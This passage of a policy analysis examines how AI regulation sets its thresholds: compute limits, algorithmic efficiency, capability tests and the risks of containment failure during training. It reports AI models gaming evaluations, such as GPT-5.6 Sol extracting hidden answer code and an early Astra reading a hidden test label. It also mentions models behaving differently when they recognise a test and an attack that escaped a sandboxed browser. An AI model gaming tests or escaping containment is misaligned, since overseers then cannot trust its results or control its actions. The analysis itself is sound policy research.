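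The treaty would also forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips outside a monitored facility. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision long common in training. At half that speed, 16 of them would reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach 10^24. Someone hiding a cluster of the permitted size could therefore run little more than small experiments, unless they combined several clusters or found much better algorithms.

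Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would have serious drawbacks. The world would give up beneficial AI capabilities, the United States would lose its technological lead, and inspections could leak secrets. Governments could also abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. But the treaty would reduce the risk of human extinction, which they say many experts put at around 10%.

That 10% concerns future advances in AI as a whole. The chance that the next run slightly above 10^24 FLOP will cause a catastrophe must be far smaller, because developers have already released dozens of models above that level. A separate calculation for each run, like the one above, would not justify the ban. MIRI's case depends on judging all the runs together, on the grounds that nobody will know beforehand which one to stop. If a halt cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, it would be worthwhile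 as long as extinction was more than 20 times as bad as the harm done by the halt. Most people would agree that it is. They are more likely to doubt that the risk is 10%, or that a treaty would halve it when some countries might cheat or refuse to join.

Someone can accept the argument for a halt without accepting a limit of 10^24 FLOP. A ban on runs larger than any so far would also stop developers from scaling up, and it would leave far more room for useful work. The lower figure provides a margin of safety against better algorithms and undiscovered dangers, and how large that margin should be is a matter of judgement. MIRI says it isn't tied to its figures. An earlier version of the treaty text, *Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, would have let the governing council grant exceptions by a two-thirds vote.

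The proposal does little to help a single state or country choose its own threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The treaty would also leave existing models in use, so it would do little about what they can already do, such as attacking computer networks. A government worried about such attacks would still need to require testing and security for models far above the cap.

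## Why do fixed compute thresholds go out of date?

The effect of a fixed compute threshold changes over time, whatever level a legislator chooses. Developers train larger models, so more models exceed the threshold and the rule becomes stricter. Developers also find ways to get the same results with less compute, so models below the threshold become more capable and the rule becomes more lenient. Both trends can continue together for years, and changing the threshold to correct for one worsens the effect of the other.

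### How fast training runs grow

When Hooker wrote in July 2024, no known model had passed the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) still found none in Epoch AI's database on 30 December 2024, though about 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25. Grok-3 came out less than two months later, trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than four times the threshold.

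Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, doubling every six months. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gives a rate of four- to fivefold a year for notable models between 2018 and 2024. Heim also worked on this later study, which was written for the European Commission's research service but does not represent the Commission's position. At four- to fivefold growth a year, a threshold set at ten times the compute of the largest existing model would last 17 to 20 months before a new model reached it.

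Since 2018, better chips, more chips and longer training runs have contributed about equally to this growth, though more recently the number of chips has mattered most. The growth depends on money and electricity, so it could slow if either runs short. It is also hard to predict how many developers will follow the leaders. Erben and colleagues forecast the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their confidence intervals across those dates ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

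### How fast a capability gets cheaper

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that developers get from a given amount of compute. It improves when they find better model designs, training methods or data. If the compute needed for some capability falls by a factor of g every year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C0 / g^t

where C0 is the compute needed at the start. The time until the capability needs only a tenth as much compute is 1 / log10(g) years. The table applies this to a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, using four estimates of g.

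| Yearly factor (g) | Source of the estimate | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 25 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | 15 months | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 16 | MIRI's Technical Governance Team, December 2025, lower figure | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60 | The same team, higher figure | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

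The lowest estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho and colleagues studied how well 231 language models predicted text, given their size and publication date. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. On this estimate alone, a tenfold fall in the compute needed could take from 17 to 47 months.

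How well a model predicts text is only loosely related to how well it can do useful or dangerous things. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and other colleagues used a statistical model to combine the results of many tests into a single scale of ability. Comparing models on that scale gave a faster rate, about sixfold a year, which they considered broadly consistent with earlier work.

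The MIRI team looked at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given test score with less compute than any earlier model. It fitted a trend line for each score and got 16 or 60, depending on how it averaged the lines. The team presented this as a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes.

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The 2024 estimate covers pre-training up to 2023, so it leaves out most of the recent gains from post-training. The MIRI estimate includes those gains, but it also includes any improvement from training models for the tests, and it counts a small model as efficient even if the model learned from the answers of a much larger one. A rate of three times a year is therefore probably too low for today's models, while 60 depends too much on one way of averaging to be the basis for a law. A regulator who planned for rates between three and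 16 would expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall tenfold within 10 to 25 months.

Erben and colleagues note that most researchers can't afford efficiency experiments at the scale of frontier models, and that breakthroughs tend to arrive suddenly. They suggest that regulators fund experiments that remove one improvement at a time to measure how much each contributed.

Even the slowest of these rates, g = 3, has large effects over a few years. The American state laws use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which dates from the executive order of October 2023. Three years later, a model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP would be about as capable as one that would have needed 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 2023. The laws exempt that model, although nobody in 2023 had trained one nearly as capable.

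### Should the number go up or down?

Whether a fixed threshold becomes too low or too high depends on its purpose. Suppose that the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP was right in late 2023, and that the compute used in training runs then grew fourfold a year while efficiency improved threefold a year. By late 2026, a regulator would have had to raise the threshold to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP to keep it at the same distance from the largest models, or lower it to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to keep it at the same level of capability. These figures differ by a factor of about 1,700, and a threshold left at 10^25 FLOP would serve neither purpose.

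Heim and Koessler give several reasons for moving a threshold. The main reason to lower it is improving efficiency, but this sets only an upper limit on how fast the threshold needs to fall, because a capability can also become less dangerous. Defenders may gain more from AI than attackers, for example by finding and fixing flaws in their software first. Society may also get better at coping with attacks and failures. But if the number of malicious users grows or institutions weaken, the same capability becomes more dangerous and the case for a lower threshold gets stronger.

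A regulator may raise the threshold after examining the covered models and finding that they pose little risk. Heim and Koessler expected this to happen if the original figure was a precaution against unknown risks. A regulator may also raise the threshold because more small developers can afford to cross it. Cheaper chips and better algorithms put capable models within reach of start-ups and academics, who then have to comply, and the regulator has to supervise them. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that raising the threshold for this reason means accepting more risk, because cheaper training doesn't make a model safer.

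They find some confusion on this point in the AI Act. Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the threshold in light of developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". More efficient hardware lets more developers afford 10^25 operations, but it doesn't change what a model trained with them can do. The article also doesn't mention new evidence about which models are dangerous, or changes in how well society can cope with them.

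Erben and colleagues wanted the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so they recommended raising the European figure from 10^25 to 10^26. They thought 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. But by Epoch AI's mid-2025 count, 10^26 would have covered only two models. A figure between 10^25 and 10^26 would have suited their target better, and there was no technical need to choose a power of ten.

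Erben and colleagues' recommendation also assumes that training compute is growing faster than efficiency. This holds if efficiency improves threefold a year, but not if it improves sixfold or more. They acknowledge that if efficiency gains overtook the growth in compute, regulators might have to lower the threshold and would then need an extra condition, such as a cut-off date, to avoid covering many obsolete models. They would lower it only as a last resort and deal with the spread of older capabilities by other means.

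### When training compute stops predicting capability

Updating the threshold helps only while training compute remains a reasonable guide to what models can do. Several changes in how developers build and use models have made it a less reliable guide.

One reason is the growth of reinforcement learning after pre-training. The European and state rules count this compute, but an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add much more ability than one spent on pre-training. Erben and colleagues warned that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept the same base models and improved them through post-training that used little compute. They saw no sign of this at the time.

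GPT-5, released in August 2025, looks like a partial example. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier and was generally less capable. OpenAI appears to have gained more by extensively post-training a smaller model. Ranking the two by training compute would therefore put the weaker model first. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's training compute to start growing again with later models, so GPT-5 may have been an exception.

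Models such as o1 also improve with more inference compute, the computation used to answer a question. For example, they can try many solutions and keep the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than the most economical amount usually makes up for about 100 times less training compute. On suitable tasks, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might therefore match one trained with 10^26. An answer that normally costs one cent would cost one to ten dollars, which is too much for a free chat service but very little for someone trying to break into a bank. A count of training operations can't include this extra compute, because the user can decide how much to use after the model is released.

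In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for the possibility that reusing an existing model in this way cuts the training compute needed by up to tenfold, so a student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP might be as capable as an ordinary model trained with 2 × 10^25. Their estimates are rough because the underlying experiments were not designed to measure this reduction. The law may also treat teacher and student differently. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned imagines a company that trains a large teacher, never offers it in the EU and sells only the student there, though Harned adds that the Act could still cover the student based on its test results.

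Several modest models can also work together. Harned describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers combined six openly available language models, each of which could see the others' answers. The combination beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of how well models follow instructions. This is weak evidence about dangerous abilities, but it shows that a system can be more capable than any model in it. Compute thresholds don't account for this because they apply to each model separately.

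Spreading training over many sites makes the operations harder for outsiders to see. It doesn't reduce their number, so a law that counts them correctly still applies. Harned notes that the 2023 executive order's reporting rule for large clusters applied to single data centres. Four linked sites, each with a quarter of the reportable capacity, would in theory be as powerful as one data centre at the limit, but none would have had to report. Google and others have been developing methods for training across distant sites, although slow connections between them still waste some of the chips' time. SB 1047 used the same capacity figure but didn't require all the capacity to be in one place.

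These changes matter most when developers publish the weights. In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best models overall. In October 2025, using a different measure, it put the gap at about three months on average. The estimates depend on the choice of tests, and open models may do better on public benchmarks than in practical work. Still, a regulator who discovers a dangerous capability in a leading model may have only months before anyone can download a model with the same capability.

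That model may also be below the threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best of its time, took less than half the compute set by the European threshold.

### Ways to update a threshold

The quickest way to update a threshold is to let an agency change the number. The 2023 executive order told the Secretary of Commerce to update its technical conditions regularly but gave no method for choosing new ones. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and the European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* says such mechanisms make the Act somewhat adaptable. But an agency can also decide to wait, and the Act requires an amendment only "when necessary".

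Scheduled reviews make it harder to put off a decision. Erben and colleagues recommend a review every six months that considers how many models the threshold covers, recent gains in capability and evidence about efficiency. Training compute roughly doubles in that time, so a regulator tracking the frontier would have to set each threshold with the end of the six months in mind. Heim and Koessler suggest checking at least every couple of months whether the threshold needs updating.

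A training run typically takes two to six months, so a developer could start one under one threshold and finish it under another. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators publish non-binding forecasts of how the threshold is likely to change. Companies could still time their releases around a known review date, or choose what to disclose to influence the result. Partly for such reasons, the study leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which could respond to a breakthrough at once and would build knowledge between decisions. Continuous assessment would also need more staff and give developers less warning of changes.

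Requiring a legislature to approve changes lets elected politicians decide who has to comply, but it is slow. Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year from 2027 and recommends changes, which only the legislature can adopt. If adopting a change took a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall in that time by two thirds at g = 3 and by 94% at g = 16.

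Automatic indexing avoids the delay because the law includes a formula for updating the threshold. If the threshold is tied to the largest training run, it jumps whenever one company trains a much bigger model. Erben and colleagues add that a leading company could influence everyone's threshold by choosing when to disclose the size of its runs, and that such an index doesn't account for improvements in efficiency.

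A May 2024 draft of SB 1047 indexed its compute threshold to expected performance. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the draft covered any model trained with enough compute to be reasonably expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The threshold would have fallen automatically as methods improved. But a developer would have had to predict its model's performance on common benchmarks before training, and could have argued about the prediction afterwards. Legislators replaced this wording with a fixed figure that a state agency could change from January 2027.

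A simpler formula could lower the threshold by a set percentage each year, but the legislature would have to choose the rate. After two years, a threshold indexed at g = 16 would be about 1/28 of one indexed at g = 3. Because the estimates differ so much, an automatic formula would probably be far off within a few years. It seems better to require an agency to review the threshold on fixed dates and publish the reasons for its decision. A legislature worried about delegating too much power could set upper and lower limits on the threshold.

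Some models need attention regardless of where the compute threshold is set, and a regulator can deal with them individually. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a model trained on biological data with 10^24 FLOP, partly because of the unusual kind of data it handles. Lowering the threshold enough to include ESM3 would also cover a very large number of harmless models. However, somebody has to notice a model before the Commission can designate it.

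### Has anyone changed the number?

For almost two years, the EU has discussed changing its threshold. In January 2025, the French government asked for an update before the rules began to apply that August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). Later that year, MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and the Commission was due to tell member states about its plans in September.

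The Commission had not set a new threshold by the end of August 2025. In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to changing it, and that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months.

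The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that the rules for general-purpose models continued to apply as planned. The Act's panel of independent scientists, appointed in June, held its second regular meeting in November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026) lists topics for the panel's initial work, which include evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control, but not the compute threshold. There was no public sign of a new threshold by the end of November.

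None of the three American states has changed its threshold of 10^26 operations either. A shared threshold makes compliance easier for developers, but it also makes updating harder, because a state that changed its threshold alone would no longer match the others, and New York amended its law to achieve that match.

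## Can tests of dangerous capabilities set the line?

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so a legislator might prefer to test for dangerous abilities directly. Many developers already use capability thresholds in their own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025 and finds such thresholds in nine of them. The policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

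### From a threat to a safeguard

Setting and applying a capability threshold takes five steps, which OpenAI's rules for biological weapons illustrate:

1. Name a threat. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.
2. Design proxy tasks. Testers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose safer tasks that need similar skills. OpenAI assumes that a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, and therefore asks models to find faults in laboratory procedures.
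3. Elicit the model's best performance, with better prompts, tools and sometimes a version that hasn't learned to refuse dangerous requests.
4. Compare the result with a stated level, such as the score of a strong human expert.
5. Apply the matching safeguards. At the High level, OpenAI must have protections against misuse in place before release. At the next level, "Critical", it also needs safeguards while it is still developing the model.

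Companies use the same labels for different dangers. Under Microsoft's policy, a model can rate High if it gives an expert meaningful help in developing a new biological weapon, whereas OpenAI's High level covers help to novices with known threats. A law that applied to every model rated "High" would therefore treat similar models differently.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the September 2026 model's results on four biology tests. For three of them, OpenAI set the threshold at roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores. For the fourth, a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge, it used the score obtained by giving the experts' most common answer to each question.

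| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

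The last column is there because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. On the multiple-choice test, Astra's two scores are equivalent to 38 and 54 correct answers out of 60, one below and one above the threshold of 48. OpenAI used the higher score, so it counted Astra as above the threshold on three of the four tests and treated the model as High.

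### Compute first, then tests

Heim and Koessler proposed a two-stage scheme in which compute is the initial filter and capability tests determine the safeguards. Suppose a developer plans two training runs of 3 × 10^25 FLOP each. Both exceed the European threshold, so the developer knows before training that it will have to test the models. Tests alone would not give it that notice. The tests then show that one model is very good at breaking into computer networks and that the other is not. The first needs strict limits on who can use its hacking abilities and strong protection against theft, while the second may need little beyond ordinary precautions. A rule based only on compute would treat both models the same way.

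European and Californian rules already work roughly this way. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires them to define measurable levels of risk based on what models can do. At least one of these levels must be higher than the model has reached, so the developer always has a next level to watch for. Under both the Code and California's SB 53, the legislature sets the compute filter and the company largely defines the second stage. As with any compute filter, small models that reason well, such as o1-mini, could escape testing entirely.

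### A policy for developers behind the frontier

One way to catch such models is to use cheap tests instead of compute in the first stage. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies whose models are still well behind the best. It has no named author or date, but it links to a December 2024 article, so it is at least that recent. Many of its figures are placeholders or blanks for each company to fill in.

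Under the template, a developer can use light precautions as long as its models meet three conditions:

- They score below the best models of early 2024 on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
- They score well below both those models and human experts on cheap tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research.
- The developer has not specially trained them on chemical or biological data.

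If a model fails any of these conditions, the developer must run much more thorough tests. For example, the template gives reference scores of 79% for human experts and 57.4% for GPT-4o on one multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols. A cautious developer might set its own threshold at 45%. A score of 46% wouldn't show that a model was dangerous, but it would trigger the more thorough tests.

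Before concluding from the thorough tests that its model lacks a dangerous ability, a developer must find tasks that any model with that ability could do, and show that its model fails them even after a serious attempt to make it succeed. The attempt should match what a malicious user with full access to the weights might try, including further training. An outside organisation reviews the results. If the developer can't rule out the ability, it must put the required safeguards in place or halt development and deployment until it can.

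The required safeguards depend on which dangerous capability a model has. If it can help with chemical or biological weapons, the developer must be able to stop most cybercriminals and insiders from stealing it, and must make its protections against misuse robust before release. If a model can automate AI research, the developer must be able to secure it against the hacking groups of major states. The developer also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the model will not cause unacceptable harm, before its staff use such a model.

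Compute plays a smaller role in the template, helping to determine when developers test again. A developer repeats the thorough tests when a new model has at least four times the "effective compute" of the last one tested, and otherwise every six months. Effective compute counts gains from better algorithms as well as extra operations. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency improves threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold, so a fourfold increase takes a little under seven months, close to the six-month interval.

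The first stage is cheap enough for a small company because it mostly uses published benchmarks. But a fixed set of scores goes out of date, much like a fixed compute threshold. An efficient small model built in late 2026 might easily beat the best models of early 2024 and still be far behind the current frontier. A regulator that adopted the template could raise the scores so that such models fall below them, provided testers had already found models at the higher level harmless.

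### Why a low score proves little

Developers can test only models that exist, so they try to get earlier warning by looking for precursors, easier abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that developers can't rely on this order. The dangerous ability may follow its precursor so quickly that it appears before the next scheduled test, or a single improvement may produce both.

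Test results can come after safeguards are already needed, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), tests over a few days in early August indicated a large advance in the model's hacking ability. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, but internal work with Astra was already under way, and the company had to pause the parts that did not meet its stricter security requirements. Test results also can't prevent harm that a model does during training or during the tests themselves.

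A low score can also result from weak elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test of whether models could exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of them. When researchers on Project Naptime gave it a better supporting program, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Under a 50% threshold, GPT-4 Turbo would have counted as safe in the original test and dangerous in the later one.

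Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can show the least a model can do but not the most. OpenAI also describes its results as a lower bound. This matters less if the regulator is worried only about amateurs, because professional testers can probably get more out of a model than amateurs can. It is a serious problem for models with published weights, since a skilled attacker has the same access as the testers and may have more time. The problem is worse still for a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no tester found.

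A model may also recognise that it is in a test and perform differently from how it would in ordinary use.

Tests become less informative as models improve. A test is saturated when the best models score too highly for it to distinguish between them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra's training data had included some of the material, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

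A saturated test can still show that a model has crossed a threshold, but it can't show whether the model is close to the next one. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four biology tests in the table above because they are saturated. It has also replaced two older tests for the Critical level with three based on unpublished experiments. In one of the older tests, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target. The number that would bind was supposed to be hidden, but some early versions of Astra inferred it from a label in the test software.

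The new biology tests had no obvious thresholds, so OpenAI set provisional ones after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all of them. For example, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60 when predicting how mutations affect a human protein. How reassuring this is depends on whether the thresholds are sensible, and OpenAI expects to change them as it learns more.

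### When a scoring choice decides the result

Even when testers agree on the tasks, they may disagree about what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

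GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended heavily on how it scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
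| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

If a law required strict safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 16 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method and covered under either of the other two. The confidence interval for the usual method also includes 16 hours, so agreeing on how to treat cheating would not settle whether the model is above the threshold.

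The right way to count cheating depends on what the regulator wants to know. A programmer who copies an answer hasn't shown that they can write the program, so it makes sense to count cheating as failure in a test of programming. But if the regulator is worried about hacking, extracting hidden code may be part of the skill it wants to measure. Discarding the attempts avoids this decision, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. A law would at least have to specify the method before anyone ran the tests, because a developer that knew the results would have a reason to argue for whichever method gave the lowest estimate.

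METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It still concluded from OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. That seems a reasonable expert judgement, though a company facing a fine could dispute it more easily than a count of training operations.

The arrangement with OpenAI also limited METR's independence. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its findings, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

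### Does a high score mean real help?

A model can answer laboratory questions better than experts and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help beginners in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together modelled how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

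Four of the 77 people with access to AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In one of the tasks, the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences or materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice such mistakes.

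The trial doesn't rule out a substantial benefit from the models. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The group with AI models did better on four of the five tasks, though most of the differences were small enough to be chance. Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those of late 2026, and people have since had more practice at using AI models.

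Still, these models already outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, yet they produced far less improvement than forecasters expected. A threshold based on test scores alone could therefore require safeguards against bioweapons for a model that helps novices only a little. OpenAI accepts that further laboratory studies could change its rating of Astra.

But regulators can't wait for a trial of every model. OpenAI released GPT-5 while this trial was still running. Regulators could instead fund occasional trials to check whether the cheaper tests still predict how much help people get from models in practice.

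### What companies do when tests are inconclusive

Companies have had to choose safeguards before the evidence was clear, and in several cases they have assumed that a model might have the dangerous ability. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes an early example. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would give the kind of help with weapons that called for safeguards at the company's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), so it released the model with them.

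In July 2025, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but OpenAI rated it High as a precaution. The resulting safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging potentially unsafe ones for expert review, according to Fortune (2025). *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as a model for other developers. More than a year later, OpenAI still describes Astra's High rating in biology as precautionary.

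OpenAI resolved its uncertainty about Astra's hacking ability in less than four weeks. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened web browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both, and built an attack that escaped from the browser and ran commands on the computer. On 1 September, OpenAI rated the model Critical.

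OpenAI could settle the question about hacking much faster because testers can try a real attack on real software in a controlled environment. In biology, they have to rely on proxies. A capability threshold is therefore easier to apply in some fields than in others, and a law might need different standards of evidence for each field.

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards without waiting for the Critical rating. When it announced on 7 August that it could not rule that level out, it was already introducing isolated test environments, encryption and monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when the model came out, also lists a behavioural evaluation that the model must pass before internal use.

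Anthropic has relied partly on comparisons between models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 did not reach the company's threshold for automating AI research, because it did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. It judged Sonnet 5's help with chemical and biological weapons to be limited, but acknowledged uncertainty. Comparisons save a lot of work, but if the original assessment was wrong, the later ones that depend on it are wrong too.

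The right safeguards also depend on who will use a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable 5.1, the one for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A capability threshold can show that a model needs safeguards, but a regulator may still want to let vetted specialists use it with fewer restrictions.

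A law could adopt the precautionary approach by presuming that every model above the compute filter needs safeguards until tests provide good evidence that it doesn't. This suits the available tests, which are better at detecting abilities than at ruling them out. But as more tests saturate, developers will find it harder to clear their models, and more harmless models will carry safeguards they don't need. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including work by people defending computer networks. A legislator might reasonably accept that drawback for security and filtering but require stronger evidence before banning a model.

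### Who decides whether to pause?

Companies can change what happens when a model crosses one of their capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve company policies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important decisions, including whether to pause development. The scores measure written commitments, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. Even so, outsiders can't hold a company to a commitment if the company hasn't said what it will do.

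In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development whenever adequate safeguards were missing. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. METR had previously counted Anthropic among eight companies whose policies included conditions for halting development.

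The revision also changed how Anthropic uses its tests. *Section 2* of an online summary of Claude Mythos Preview's evaluations says that the company now focuses less on whether a model has crossed a particular threshold and more on its overall risk, which it describes in regular reports. Mythos Preview saturated many of the tests, so Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risks remained low depended partly on judgement. Writing about an earlier model in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release it but thought the company's process for making such decisions was "breaking down".

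Relying less on strict thresholds is a reasonable response to saturated tests, as long as the company explains its judgements well enough for others to challenge them. The change on pausing is harder to defend on safety grounds, because a model is no less dangerous when a competitor has a similar one. Anthropic's position makes more sense as a response to competition, since a company that pauses alone may fall behind a less careful rival. But if all the leading developers followed the same rule and none had a significant lead, none of them would pause. A legal duty to pause that applied to all of them would solve this problem within one country, though not between countries.

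## When do training, testing and internal use become risky?

A duty to pause before release comes too late to prevent harm that a model does while its developer is still working on it. How much harm it can do then depends on its capabilities, what it can access and how often containment fails. Containment means the barriers that keep a model's actions inside the machines set aside for it.

Suppose a developer carries out 10,000 test runs and containment fails in 0.1% of them. The expected loss is

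n × q × L

where n is the number of runs, q is the failure rate and L is the average loss from one failure. Here n × q is 10 failures, whatever the model. If the model can do little more than clutter a disk, each failure might cost $100 to clean up, or $1,000 in total. If it can break into other companies' networks and does $10 million of damage each time, the same 10 failures cost $100 million. The loss figures are invented, but they help explain why safety policies long concentrated on release. With a weak model, nearly all the risk comes from the large number of people who will use it. With a strong one, a developer can cause a serious accident before it has decided whether to release anything.

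To bring the expected loss for the stronger model back to $1,000, the developer would have to cut the failure rate to one in 100 million runs. It could not confirm this by testing. Even after 10,000 runs without a failure, the standard 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.03%, which is 30,000 times too high. A clean record is weak evidence when a single failure can be very costly, so the developer also has to limit what the model can reach and be able to stop it quickly.

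The failure rate may also rise above 0.1%. A model that is better at hacking is better at getting out of its test machine and can do more damage once it is out.

### The dangers at each stage

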